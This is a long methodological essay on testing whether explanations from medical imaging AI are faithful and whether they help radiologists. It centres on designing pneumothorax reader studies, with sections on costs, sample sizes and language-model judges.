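| Inserted as the model's own reasoning | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| Inserted, edits of left or right only | 17.2 | 47.4 |

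Rewording the text without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content. Bhowal and Mahanta consider insertion the stronger test, because a model can disregard evidence in a prompt as someone else's claim. In that test, the reasoning influenced most answers. Of the clinical edits, changing the side affected LLaVA-Med's answers least. For MedGemma, this was true only when the text appeared as evidence in the prompt. Each model was tested on fewer than 40 such edits, but the weakness is worrying in pneumothorax, where doctors have to know which side to drain.

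The study covers two small models, whose reasoning averaged only 11 and 30 words. It also leaves open whether the text reflects the image, since a model's answer may follow its text closely even when the text has little to do with the image. When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the scan with a plain grey image, the share of MedGemma's answers that changed after an edit rose from 55.9% to 68.3%. The scan had evidently kept some answers from changing, but text alone was enough to change most of them. The mammography study likewise found that a model's answer, confidence and explanation can be consistent with each other while being largely disconnected from the image.

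### The case for agreement

Agreement can still be good evidence if other tests have already shown that the explanation is faithful. If a model relies on a tube in the right lung, a faithful heatmap is unlikely to match a radiologist's mark on the left. Faithful heatmaps therefore produce fewer matches when the model relies on a shortcut, so each match is stronger evidence that it didn't.

Xiong and colleagues found support for this when they compared the regions MedFocus chose with the experts' boxes for all the original questions. Overlap tended to be lowest where the model answered wrongly, higher where it was right but failed the editing tests, and highest where it was right and passed them. For this method, which measures how much the model itself depends on each region, agreement with experts was associated with reliance on the marked evidence.

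Agreement is also stronger evidence when the explanation is detailed. "Right lung" can match a radiologist's account by luck, but a model that had used only a chest tube would be less likely to name the correct side, the pleural line, the missing lung markings beyond it and the change since the previous day. Detailed agreement is weaker evidence if the model was trained to imitate radiologists' explanations, because it may have learned that these details belong together. It is strongest in unusual cases, where the standard description would be wrong.

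Agreement can also be defended without any claim about the model, on the grounds that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a highlight leads a radiologist to a pleural line they had missed, the patient benefits, even if the model was responding to something else. The radiologist can check the line for themselves, as they could if a colleague had pointed to it. Several of the radiologists interviewed in Thailand used their software as a prompt to look again.

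The defence is sound for findings that the radiologist can verify on the image. It is much weaker when the model answers "no pneumothorax", because there may be nothing to point at. A model that relies on tubes is likely to give this answer wrongly when a patient with a pneumothorax has no tube yet. An unfaithful explanation might also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Only experiments on diagnosis can show whether the help outweighs these risks, because that depends on what clinicians do with the explanation.

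### Keeping the claims apart

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose four criteria that keep these claims separate. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software. They use "fidelity" for what other researchers call faithfulness.

| Criterion | Claim about the explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It stays much the same when the image changes slightly | Add noise or rotate the image, then compare explanations |
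| Plausibility | It matches what an expert would mark or say | Measure overlap with experts' marks |
| Fidelity | It reflects what the model used | Randomise the weights or remove the highlighted evidence |
| Usefulness | It helps the expert with the task | Compare experts' work with and without it |

An explanation can meet one criterion and fail another. Lago and colleagues give the example of a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this information has low plausibility but high fidelity.

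The researchers tested the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which had a lesion in an exactly known position. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of a network to see what changes, did better on plausibility and fidelity than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the feature maps. But fidelity was hard to judge. In one example, removing the brightest region changed the heatmap a great deal but didn't change the model's prediction. The researchers count this as a sign of higher fidelity, but if the prediction stays the same without the region, the model probably didn't need it.

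Lago and colleagues recommend testing the criteria in the order of the table, so that experts review only explanations that have passed the tests that need fewer resources. This is sensible for deciding what to show clinicians, the users they have in mind, but it is the wrong order for finding out whether a model is sound. A heatmap centred on a chest tube would fail on plausibility, and researchers would discard it before checking whether the model relied on the tube. Developers checking whether a model relies on shortcuts should test fidelity first, then investigate the faithful explanations that radiologists find implausible.

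## Designing a reading experiment that isolates the explanation

Researchers need a reader study to find out whether an explanation improves diagnosis. In a reader study, several readers interpret a fixed set of images under specified conditions. Suppose a hospital recruits 20 radiologists and collects 200 chest X-rays to test whether a model's heatmaps help radiologists detect pneumothorax. The experiment has to separate the effect of the heatmap from the effects of practice, seeing the model's answer and looking at the image a second time.

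### Four arms

An arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares. This experiment needs four:

- **No AI.** The radiologist sees only the X-ray.
- **Answer alone.** The radiologist also sees the model's answer, such as "pneumothorax, right side".
- **Answer with the model's explanation.** The heatmap appears with the same answer.
- **Answer with a radiologist's explanation.** A radiologist who is not one of the readers marks the evidence on the image, and the mark appears with the same answer.

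| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Answer alone against no AI | Does the model's answer help? |
| Heatmap against answer alone | Does the heatmap add anything to the answer? |
| Heatmap against no AI | Does the whole product help? |
| Radiologist's mark against answer alone | Would even a colleague's explanation help with this task? |
| Heatmap against radiologist's mark | How far does the model's explanation fall short of a colleague's? |

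Comparing the heatmap arm with an arm without AI doesn't isolate the heatmap's effect, because the heatmap arm also adds the AI's answer. Suppose radiologists find 60% of pneumothoraces without AI and 70% with the answer and heatmap. If they would have found 60% with the answer alone, the heatmap produced the whole gain. If they would have found 70%, it contributed nothing, and if they would have found 75%, it lowered detection by 5 percentage points.

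The Tokyo study of CXR-AID has this problem, since Nakamura and colleagues compared only readings with and without the program. The heatmap also gives the answer, because it appears only when the program has detected something. To separate their effects, researchers would have to build a version that gives the answer without the heatmap.

When the pocket of air was more than 35 millimetres across on CT, the program found 97.4% of pneumothoraces, and residents improved from 71.4% to 88.9%. The program found only 44.9% of the smaller ones, and residents did not improve significantly on those. Residents improved most where the program's answers were most accurate, which could be because the answers caused most of the improvement. Helpful heatmaps would produce the same pattern, though, because a heatmap can't point to air that the program has missed.

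In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) criticise a well-known study of anesthesiologists for also omitting a prediction-only condition. Its five doctors judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery either unaided or with both a prediction and its explanation. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) included a prediction-only condition in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Their radiologists read chest X-rays for lung cancer with no AI, with the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", and with the label plus a box around the suspicious area.

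In the arm with a radiologist's explanation, the radiologist's mark should look like the model's heatmap, or readers may respond to the format rather than the content. The model's answer also has to stay the same, even when it is wrong. If the model has mistaken a skin fold for a pleural line, the explaining radiologist should mark the fold as the best available evidence for the model's answer. Correcting the model would give readers a better answer as well as a different explanation.

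Researchers with enough readers could add a placebo condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave all their participants two, one with randomly chosen explanations and one with plainly irrelevant ones, to check whether the mere presence of an explanation changed decisions. With X-rays, the placebo could be a heatmap made for another patient. If it helped readers as much as the real heatmap, the benefit would not come from the real heatmap's content.

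### Assigning readers and X-rays

In a between-reader design, each radiologist works in only one arm, so nothing they learn from the heatmaps can affect their readings without AI. The drawback is that radiologists differ greatly. In a chest X-ray experiment with 140 radiologists, sensitivity without AI ranged from 20.0% to 92.7% (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*). With only five radiologists in each arm, one unusually weak reader could decide the result.

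A crossover design puts every radiologist in every arm, so that each radiologist's results can be compared across arms. Radiologists may remember images they have already read, so researchers leave a gap between readings of the same images, called a washout period. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guide for companies that test detection software, recommends at least four weeks. With four arms, that means at least 12 weeks of waiting.

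Many studies wait less time. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found gaps of a few hours to two months. It notes that readers may remember difficult cases for a long time, but that their diagnostic standards may change over a very long gap.

A washout also doesn't remove the effects of the order of the arms. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists always read with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so any difference in reading time could come partly from growing familiarity with the task. Bernstein and colleagues always put the session without AI first and the session with boxes last, so that earlier help could not influence later readings. This order protects the unaided readings, but it also means that readers had the most practice by the time they saw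 the boxes.

The FDA's remedy is to have readers see half of the cases with AI in the first session and the other half with AI in the second, so that session effects cancel out. *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support* used this design with a four-week washout.

Readers can also work in every arm without seeing any image twice. Yu and colleagues analysed data from both designs. In one, 107 radiologists read 60 different cases, half with AI. In the other, 33 more radiologists read the same 60 cases under four conditions. Showing the same images again allows a direct comparison of how one radiologist reads one image with and without help. With different images, readers can't remember an image from an earlier arm, but more readings are needed for the same precision.

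The pneumothorax experiment can use different images, since it has 200 X-rays. The arms rotate so that every X-ray appears in every arm, but for different readers:

| X-rays | Readers 1–5 | Readers 6–10 | Readers 11–15 | Readers 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | No AI | Answer alone | Heatmap | Radiologist's mark |
| 51–100 | Answer alone | Heatmap | Radiologist's mark | No AI |
| 101–150 | Heatmap | Radiologist's mark | No AI | Answer alone |
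| 151–200 | Radiologist's mark | No AI | Answer alone | Heatmap |

This is a Latin square, a layout in which each arm occurs once in every row and column. Each radiologist reads 50 X-rays per arm, so each arm receives 1,000 readings. The software randomly assigns radiologists to the groups and shuffles all 200 X-rays separately for each radiologist, which spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly over the arms.

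A radiologist who learns from the heatmaps that the model confuses skin folds with air may also become more careful with answers shown without heatmaps. This would make the heatmaps look less useful than they are. Only a between-reader design would avoid the problem.

### Recording the reader's reasoning first

Each reading has three steps:

1. The radiologist studies the X-ray and records a diagnosis, a confidence from 0 to 100, the location of any pneumothorax and a short reason. The software then locks these answers.
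2. The software reveals the material for that arm. In the no-AI arm, it simply shows the X-ray again.
3. The radiologist records a final diagnosis, confidence, location and reason.

Radiologists lock in their answers first because they can no longer give an independent account of the image once they have seen a heatmap. These answers record the radiologists' own reasoning, which can be compared with the model's explanation. They also show whether the explanation changed the diagnosis or only the reason for it.

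In a sequential design, like the one used in Tokyo, readers interpret each image first without help and then with it. This largely removes the variation that arises when the same person reads an image on different days. However, the FDA warns of two biases, both of which would exaggerate the benefit of the AI. Readers get extra time with the image, and some may report too little in the unaided reading because they know help is coming.

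The no-AI arm controls for the extra time because it also includes a second look. If radiologists correct 3% of their diagnoses just by looking again, that 3% will appear in all four arms and cancel out when the arms are compared. To discourage careless first readings, the FDA suggests leaving a random share of cases without AI and revealing which ones only after the unaided reading. Likewise, radiologists in this experiment don't learn which arm a case is in until they have committed to a first diagnosis, and a quarter of cases get no AI help.

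Committing to an answer may make people more resistant to advice, so the experiment tests software that radiologists consult after their own reading. If a product displays its marks from the start, the FDA recommends a crossover between separate unaided and aided sessions. That design has no initial answer, so researchers have to infer the effect of the advice by comparing arms.

The display and the available clinical information should also match the intended use. Bernstein and colleagues used a clinical reading room with its standard monitors. In the fracture study, readers used their own computers, which suited the question because emergency doctors often read X-rays on ordinary screens. The Tokyo doctors had high-resolution displays but no clinical information. Radiologists who normally have the patient's history and earlier images should have them in the experiment too, or the AI may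 seem useful only because it replaces information that the researchers removed.

Before the experiment starts, the radiologists should practise on separate X-rays to learn what the colours mean and how to use the confidence scale. The experiment still does not fully reproduce clinical work, because the radiologists know that no patient depends on their answers.

### Choosing X-rays and establishing the diagnosis

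Pneumothorax is too rare for an ordinary week's X-rays to provide enough cases, so researchers enrich the set with X-rays that show the condition, as Nakamura and colleagues did. In this experiment, 80 of the 200 X-rays show a pneumothorax, 20 in each block of 50. Readers who notice that disease is common in the set may start to report it more readily, which the FDA calls context bias. This bias affects every arm, so comparisons between arms are more reliable than the absolute figures.

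The set should include small pneumothoraces as well as large ones. It also needs images that the model or the reader could misread, such as those showing skin folds, which caused false alarms from the program in Tokyo, or the air-filled spaces of severe emphysema, which caused four more.

In Tokyo, 44% of the sides of the chest with a pneumothorax already had a chest tube, and software can't give an early warning to doctors who have already treated the patient. There was no sign that the program relied on the tubes, because they were about as common among the pneumothoraces it detected (45%) as among those it missed (42%). A new experiment should still include untreated patients, and patients who have a tube for a reason other than pneumothorax.

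For each X-ray, the researchers need a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. Nakamura and colleagues used CT scans taken within six hours of the X-ray, at a median interval of 52 minutes for patients with a pneumothorax. They left out 22 sides of the chest where doctors had inserted a tube in the time between the two images, since the tube would have changed the amount of air. The right interval depends on the disease. Bernstein and colleagues allowed two weeks between X-ray and CT, which is reasonable for lung cancer but far too long for a pneumothorax.

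A panel of radiologists is a weaker standard when it sees only the same X-ray as the readers. Nakamura and colleagues cite a review in which X-rays of patients lying flat revealed only 47% of pneumothoraces. A panel using such images could miss many real cases, and the study would then count a reader's correct detection of one as a false alarm. The panel might also favour an explanation that looks conventional over one that points to something subtle.

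CT also has a drawback, because doctors order it mainly for sicker patients. The study can sometimes include patients without a CT scan if follow-up images or their later course settle the diagnosis. A panel can be the best option for pneumonia, since a single scan may not be enough to diagnose it. Yu and colleagues averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists. The FDA advises against using anyone who helps set the reference standard as a reader.

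### Including wrong advice on purpose

An experiment can test whether explanations help radiologists reject wrong answers only if it includes wrong answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, each radiologist would see only two or three errors among 50 X-rays, so researchers include more. Bernstein and colleagues made the advice wrong in 12 of 90 cases (13%), and Matsumoto and colleagues in 36 of 180 (20%).

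An error rate of 20% suits the pneumothorax experiment. In each block of 50 X-rays, the model misses four of the 20 pneumothoraces and raises six false alarms on the other 30 X-rays. Each arm then has 200 readings with wrong advice. If the error rate were much higher, radiologists would learn to ignore the model, and the experiment would underestimate over-reliance.

How often the AI's advice is correct can decide whether AI appears to help. Suppose radiologists are right 88% of the time without AI. With it, they are right 92% of the time when the advice is correct and 60% when it is wrong.

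| Share of advice that is wrong | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the experiment | 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 60% = 85.6% | 88% |
| 5%, as in practice | 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 60% = 90.4% | 88% |

Researchers should report results separately for readings with correct and incorrect advice, then weight them by the model's real error rate. The weighted figure is still an estimate, because people may trust a model more when they rarely see it fail.

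The errors also have to be believable. Matsumoto and colleagues placed false boxes on overlapping ribs and nipple shadows, which readers often mistake for lesions. But a radiologist drew these boxes, and Bernstein and colleagues didn't use a real AI either. Invented advice gives researchers full control and is adequate for studying how people respond to a box, but it can't test an explanation method, because a heatmap someone drew for a made-up answer doesn't come from the model.

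For that purpose, the hospital should run its model on a large pool of X-rays and select some that the model really gets wrong, along with the heatmaps it produced. The FDA advises against enriching a study with cases chosen by the software's performance because this distorts the estimated benefit, which is another reason to weight the results. Cases the model gets wrong may also be hard for people, but the no-AI arm measures that difficulty because other radiologists read the same X-rays without advice.

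Readers behave differently depending on what they know about the errors. Matsumoto and colleagues correctly told their radiologists that the boxes had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* first showed readers five correct examples to build trust, and did not tell them how the study worked. Bernstein and colleagues told readers a cover story about comparing several AI programs, and explained the deception afterwards. They excluded one of their six radiologists, who had not fully believed the story. Telling readers the model's usual accuracy, but not which answers are wrong, is closer to what a hospital would do.

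### Measuring the outcome

Sensitivity is the share of pneumothoraces that a radiologist finds, and specificity is the share of X-rays without one that they correctly call negative. Accuracy combines the two and depends on the mix of cases, so it shouldn't be reported alone. The FDA also recommends measuring how often a random X-ray with the disease gets a higher confidence rating than a random one without it. Rueckel and colleagues used the same measure for algorithms. Unlike sensitivity, it does not rise merely because a radiologist calls more X-rays positive.

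The locked first answers make it possible to measure how people use advice:

- **Over-reliance** is the share of cases in which a radiologist was right at first, saw wrong advice and switched to it.
- **Rejection of correct advice** is the share of cases in which a radiologist was wrong at first, saw correct advice and kept the wrong answer.

Suppose radiologists who see heatmaps are initially right in 150 of the 200 readings with wrong advice, then switch to the wrong answer in 30 of those 150, or 20%. If radiologists in the no-AI arm also abandon 4% of their correct answers on a second look at the same X-rays, over-reliance on the advice accounts for only about 16 of those 20 percentage points.

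A good explanation reduces both over-reliance and the rejection of correct advice, compared with the answer alone. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive also reduces the rejection of correct advice, but it increases over-reliance. A change in overall accuracy could hide this increase, because it depends on how often the model is right.

The pneumothorax experiment should also score location, counting a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side of the chest as an error. Bernstein and colleagues asked only whether the patient needed a follow-up scan, so they could not be certain that a radiologist who correctly said "yes" had seen the tumour.

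A radiologist's confidence is useful mainly when compared with the truth. Yu and colleagues measured the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and the reference standard. An 80% probability of pneumothorax is 20 points off if the pneumothorax is definite and 80 points off if the lung is healthy. The experiment should also measure reading time, because an explanation that doesn't improve accuracy may still make reading faster or slower.

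The hospital should name its main outcome and main comparison before it sees any results, because with several outcomes and five comparisons, at least one result will probably look significant by chance. Here the main comparison would be the heatmap against the answer alone.

### Why 1,000 readings are not 1,000 independent results

Each arm has 1,000 readings, but they come from only 20 people. A cautious radiologist will call many doubtful X-rays positive, so that person's readings resemble one another. The within-reader correlation ρ measures this resemblance. If each reader contributes *m* readings, the design effect estimates how much information is lost:

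design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 50 readings each and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 1,000 readings carry about as much information as 290 independent ones (1,000 / 3.45).

| Readers | X-rays each | Total readings | Equivalent independent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 290 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 |

Doubling the number of readers doubles the information, but using twice as many X-rays adds little. With 20 readers and this correlation, no number of X-rays could provide more information than 400 independent readings.

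This calculation applies to the average in a single arm. When each radiologist works in every arm, a radiologist's general caution largely cancels out of the comparison. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences in how much the heatmap helps each radiologist.

The design effect also ignores the fact that readers share cases. If a faint pleural line fools one radiologist, it will probably fool others. Multi-reader multi-case analysis allows for both kinds of dependence. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe a common version, the Obuchowski–Rockette model:

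θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + *R*ⱼ + (τ*R*)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θ̂ᵢⱼ is the measured performance of reader *j* in arm *i*, and μ is the overall average. τᵢ is the effect of the arm, which is what the researchers want to know. *R*ⱼ is the reader's general skill, and (τ*R*)ᵢⱼ is how much more or less than average that reader gains from the arm. The error εᵢⱼ reflects the particular X-rays in the study. These errors can be correlated, because a different set of X-rays would have made the task easier or harder for everyone. Researchers can estimate the correlations by leaving out one X-ray at a time and seeing how the results change together.

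Researchers must also decide which readers and patients the result should apply to. If they treat both readers and cases as samples from larger groups, the conclusion extends to similar radiologists and patients. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for this. With fewer, the conclusion should cover only the readers who took part. Nakamura and colleagues adjusted for repeated images of the same patient but report no adjustment for readings by the same doctor, so their result is best understood as a finding about their six readers, three residents and three specialists.

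The number of readers can matter more than the number of images. Hillis and Schartz used data from an MRI study of tears in the aorta to calculate how many readers and cases a study would need to detect a difference of 0.05 in the measure based on confidence ratings. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require six readers with 170 cases or five readers with 213. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. These figures assume that every reader sees every case in both arms. In the rotating design above, each reader sees a case in only one arm, so the hospital needs a calculation for that design and a statistical model with separate terms for readers and cases.

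The experiment should also be designed to detect a small effect. Adding a heatmap to the AI's answer will probably help radiologists less than the answer itself does, and detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as much data. A study large enough to show that an AI product helps may therefore be far too small to show that its explanations help.

### When a different design gave a different conclusion

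Evidence that these choices matter comes from outside medicine. Amarasinghe and colleagues studied fraud detection in online shopping, where analysts review suspicious credit card purchases. An earlier experiment in 2021 had used three professional analysts and real transactions, and it credited explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it with the same three analysts and the same explanation methods, but made the task more like the analysts' real work:

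- Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, its actual rate, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they could at work.
- The main outcome was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. An undetected fraud cost three times the value of the purchase, and a wrongly blocked sale cost 0.8 times its value.
- Each arm had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.
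- Two new arms showed random or irrelevant explanations.

| Arm | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| With the model's risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s |
| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s |
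| Score and random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not clearly reduce the revenue lost. Adding explanations improved neither accuracy nor revenue. TreeSHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14, yet analysts were more often sure of their decisions with the real explanations than with the score alone. If the study had compared only two conditions, the transaction data alone and the score with TreeSHAP, it would have found a gain of more than five percentage points in accuracy, and readers might have attributed that gain to the explanation.

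Amarasinghe and colleagues made several changes at once, so their experiment can't establish which one reversed the earlier conclusion. The new outcome measure isn't the whole reason, because explanations did not significantly improve ordinary accuracy either. The experiment also had only three analysts, too few to rule out a modest effect of explanations.

The arms also followed a fixed order. Analysts saw the data alone, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the random and irrelevant ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end, which would make TreeSHAP look slow by comparison. Rotating the order would have separated the effect of each explanation from that of practice.

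## What expert time costs and how studies save it

Most of the expert time in a reader study goes on the readings themselves, and researchers can estimate its cost before they recruit anyone:

cost = (*R* × *N* × *K* × *t* / 60) × *w* + *F*

*R* is the number of readers, *N* the number of cases, *K* the number of conditions in which each reader sees each case, *t* the minutes per reading and *w* the hourly rate. *F* covers training, the reference standard, ethics approval and software. Halving *R*, *N*, *K* or *t* halves the total reading time, but each cut weakens the study in a different way.

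### Two budgets

The median US radiologist earned $420,860 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*. The bureau's yearly and hourly figures for all physicians imply a working year of 2,080 hours, so the radiologist's rate is about $202 an hour. Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year* reports a Medscape survey of about 177 radiologists, whose average pay would come to $275 an hour over the same hours. Neither rate includes the value of the clinical work a hospital loses while its radiologists take part in a study.

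| | CheXthought's recordings | A reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 103,592 traces × 6.9 minutes | 20 readers × 60 cases × 3 conditions × 2 minutes |
| Expert time | 11,900 hours | 120 hours |
| Cost at $202 an hour | $2.4 million | $24,200 |
| Cost at $275 an hour | $3.3 million | $33,000 |

Traces in CheXthought took a median of 5.3 minutes and a mean of 6.9. The total time has to be calculated from the mean, because the median doesn't reflect how long the slowest traces took and would understate the total by almost 2,800 hours.

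The work would cost $2.4 million at US radiologists' pay, but the actual cost was probably far lower. Attending and staff radiologists recorded only 34.5% of the traces, and residents recorded most of the rest. Sharma and colleagues report no payment and list a consortium of contributors among the authors, so contributors may have worked for credit. Participants spent about 24 hours each on average. Twenty attending radiologists then reviewed the traces, which would add 1,700 hours at one minute per trace.

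Training each reader for half an hour adds 10 hours to the reader study. Setting the reference standard adds another 15 hours if a panel of three spends five minutes on each case. The total is then 145 hours and $29,300, excluding ethics approval and software.

The minutes per reading can matter more than any other number in the formula. Radiologists in the *GazeVaLM* experiment took 26.5 seconds to diagnose an X-ray. At that speed, the study's 3,600 readings would take about 27 hours. If readers explained their reasoning as fully as in CheXthought, the same readings would take 414 hours. Researchers can reduce this time by asking for full reasoning on only a random share of cases.

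### More readers or more cases

Suppose a study measures how many percentage points a heatmap adds to readers' accuracy, compared with the AI's answer alone. If every reader sees every case, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

SE = √(σ_R²/*R* + σ_C²/*N* + σ_E²/(*RN*))

σ_R is how much the effect varies between readers, σ_C is how much it varies between cases, and σ_E is the remaining variation. The table uses invented values of 10, 20 and 40 points.

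| Readers | Cases | Reading time | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 120 hours | $24,200 | 3.6 points |
| 40 | 60 | 240 hours | $48,500 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 120 | 240 hours | $48,500 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 400 | 120 hours | $24,200 | 6.0 points |

In this example, doubling the number of readers helps about as much as doubling the number of cases. Adding readers is better if heatmaps help some radiologists and confuse others. Adding cases is better if the effect depends on the image, for example if heatmaps help with small pneumothoraces but mislead readers when there is a skin fold.

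With three readers, the standard error would be at least 5.8 points however many cases they read, so the study would miss any modest benefit. Three radiologists are still enough to establish facts about the explanations themselves, such as confirming that a written explanation mistakenly puts a left-sided pneumothorax on the right.

Three radiologists are too few to establish how widely radiologists share an opinion. If two thirds of all radiologists would accept an explanation, the chance that most of a random panel of three would reject it is 3 × (2/3) × (1/3)² + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or about 26%.

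In their review, Ud Din and colleagues rated studies with 10 to 19 clinicians as having a moderate risk of bias and did not mark down studies with 20 or more for size. The median study had 10. They based the lower limit of 10 on research into expert consensus and interviews, so it doesn't show how many readers a diagnostic experiment needs.

### Simpler tasks and less expensive participants

In the kind of partial task that Doshi-Velez and Kim allow, a radiologist can judge only whether a marked line is a pleural line and skip the rest of the image. But the study then can't show whether the mark would have made them stop searching too early when reading the whole image.

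Changing the task can also reverse a result. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed online participants 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and its explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, participants who had to predict the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar meals. In another, participants who made the decision themselves with the AI's help preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they noticed the AI's errors better when they saw the similar meals.

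Radiologists might respond differently, but the result is a reason not to replace diagnosis with predicting the model's answer in a study. Buçinca and colleagues also ran an in-person study in which participants thought aloud, and they suspect that thinking aloud made people put in more effort than usual. A reading experiment that also records spoken reasoning may therefore underestimate over-reliance.

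Trainees earn less than attending radiologists, but they don't work faster. In CheXthought, the median trace took 5.2 minutes for residents in their second year after medical school and 5.0 minutes for attending and staff radiologists. Agreement across the 14 findings was lower among these residents (kappa 0.68) than among the attending and staff radiologists (0.79), with more senior residents in between (0.73 to 0.75). Senior residents may be adequate for marking common findings, but they are a poor substitute for specialists in a test of whether explanations help. In Tokyo, residents found more pneumothoraces with the software's help, while specialists found hardly any more.

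Lay participants cost far less. Buçinca and colleagues paid them $2 for about seven minutes, or $17 an hour, a twelfth of the radiologists' rate. Large groups are also easier to recruit. *GANterfactual*, which compared counterfactual images with heatmaps, calculated in advance that it needed 37 people in each of its three groups and recruited 122 to allow for dropouts. Participants had to pass a quiz about the task and earned a bonus if they correctly predicted at least two thirds of the classifier's answers.

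Lay participants who saw heatmaps often thought the classifier was looking at particular organs, when it was mainly responding to how cloudy the lungs were. Those who saw LIME heatmaps predicted the classifier's answers much less well than the counterfactual group did, but they did not trust it significantly less. A lay study can therefore show that a display confuses people or inspires unjustified trust. It can't establish whether the display would correct a radiologist's diagnosis, because lay people have no expert diagnosis to correct.

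### Existing records, automatic checks and early stopping

Recording CheXthought took as many hours as 99 reader studies of the size above, but the traces are public and other researchers can reuse them. Comparing a new model with these records measures only agreement, because the radiologists never saw the new model's explanations. Some collections also cover very few people, such as an older eye-tracking dataset of 1,083 X-rays that contains the gaze of a single radiologist. A model may also have been trained on the public records, which would inflate its agreement with them. Sharma and colleagues have held back more traces for future tests.

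Automatic checks can remove some bad explanations before radiologists see them. Hiding the relevant part of an X-ray and checking whether the model still reports the finding takes no new expert time if that part is already marked. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) trained models to check each written statement against the patient's report and a cited reference text. When the threshold was set so that each model accepted 90% of the supported test examples, the models still accepted an average of 23.9% of AI-written statements that contradicted the report.

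Suppose a vision-language model writes 1,000 statements, and 200 of them contradict the report. If those rates held, the check would pass 720 of the 800 supported statements and 48 of the 200 contradicted ones. Radiologists would have 232 fewer statements to read, and the share of contradicted ones would fall from 20% to about 6%, but the check would also discard the other 80 supported statements. If the radiologist who wrote the report had missed a pneumothorax, a correct statement about it would count as a contradiction.

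A stopping rule saves time when the result becomes clear early. Researchers could analyse the data after 10 of the 20 readers have finished and stop if the heatmap's largest plausible benefit is too small to matter, saving 60 hours, or $12,100. They need to set the rule in advance. Checking the results five times and stopping as soon as *p* falls below 0.05 raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Stopping early because of an apparent benefit also tends to exaggerate that benefit, and leaves fewer readings in which to detect over-reliance.

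### Language models as judges and simulated readers

Researchers also use language models to score reports or explanations according to written instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between the models' scores and experts' scores in many settings. Reliability varied greatly with the task, the scoring instructions and the model, and the review recommends using the models alongside experts rather than as replacements.

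Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, compared model judges with radiologists. The judges scored radiology reports against reference reports. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of reports and checks whether the judge and the radiologists rank them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

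The best combination of model and instructions reached 0.463 on 444 reports covering several types of scan. If there were no ties, this would mean the judge ranked about 73% of pairs in the same order as the radiologists, compared with 50% by guessing.

Counting the errors that GPT-4.1 mini found worked better on chest X-ray reports, scoring 0.561, but the same method scored only 0.197 on the mixed scans. The radiologists had counted errors in the chest X-ray reports but given the mixed-scan reports an overall score, which may explain much of the difference. More reasoning did not reliably help. With one set of instructions, Claude Opus's score fell from 0.449 at low reasoning effort to 0.200 at high effort. Bologna and colleagues also found that judges tend to miscount omissions, which is a serious weakness because a report could omit a finding such as a pneumothorax.

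Other measures can make agreement look better. In *RadJEPA* (2026), two clinical annotators and three small language models graded 500 generated chest X-ray reports. The models' majority vote was within one point of the human score for 94.2% of reports. But the kappa for all five raters was 0.71 on whether a report was acceptable. Two of the three models, Gemma and MedGemma, are closely related, so they may make the same errors, which a majority vote can't remove.

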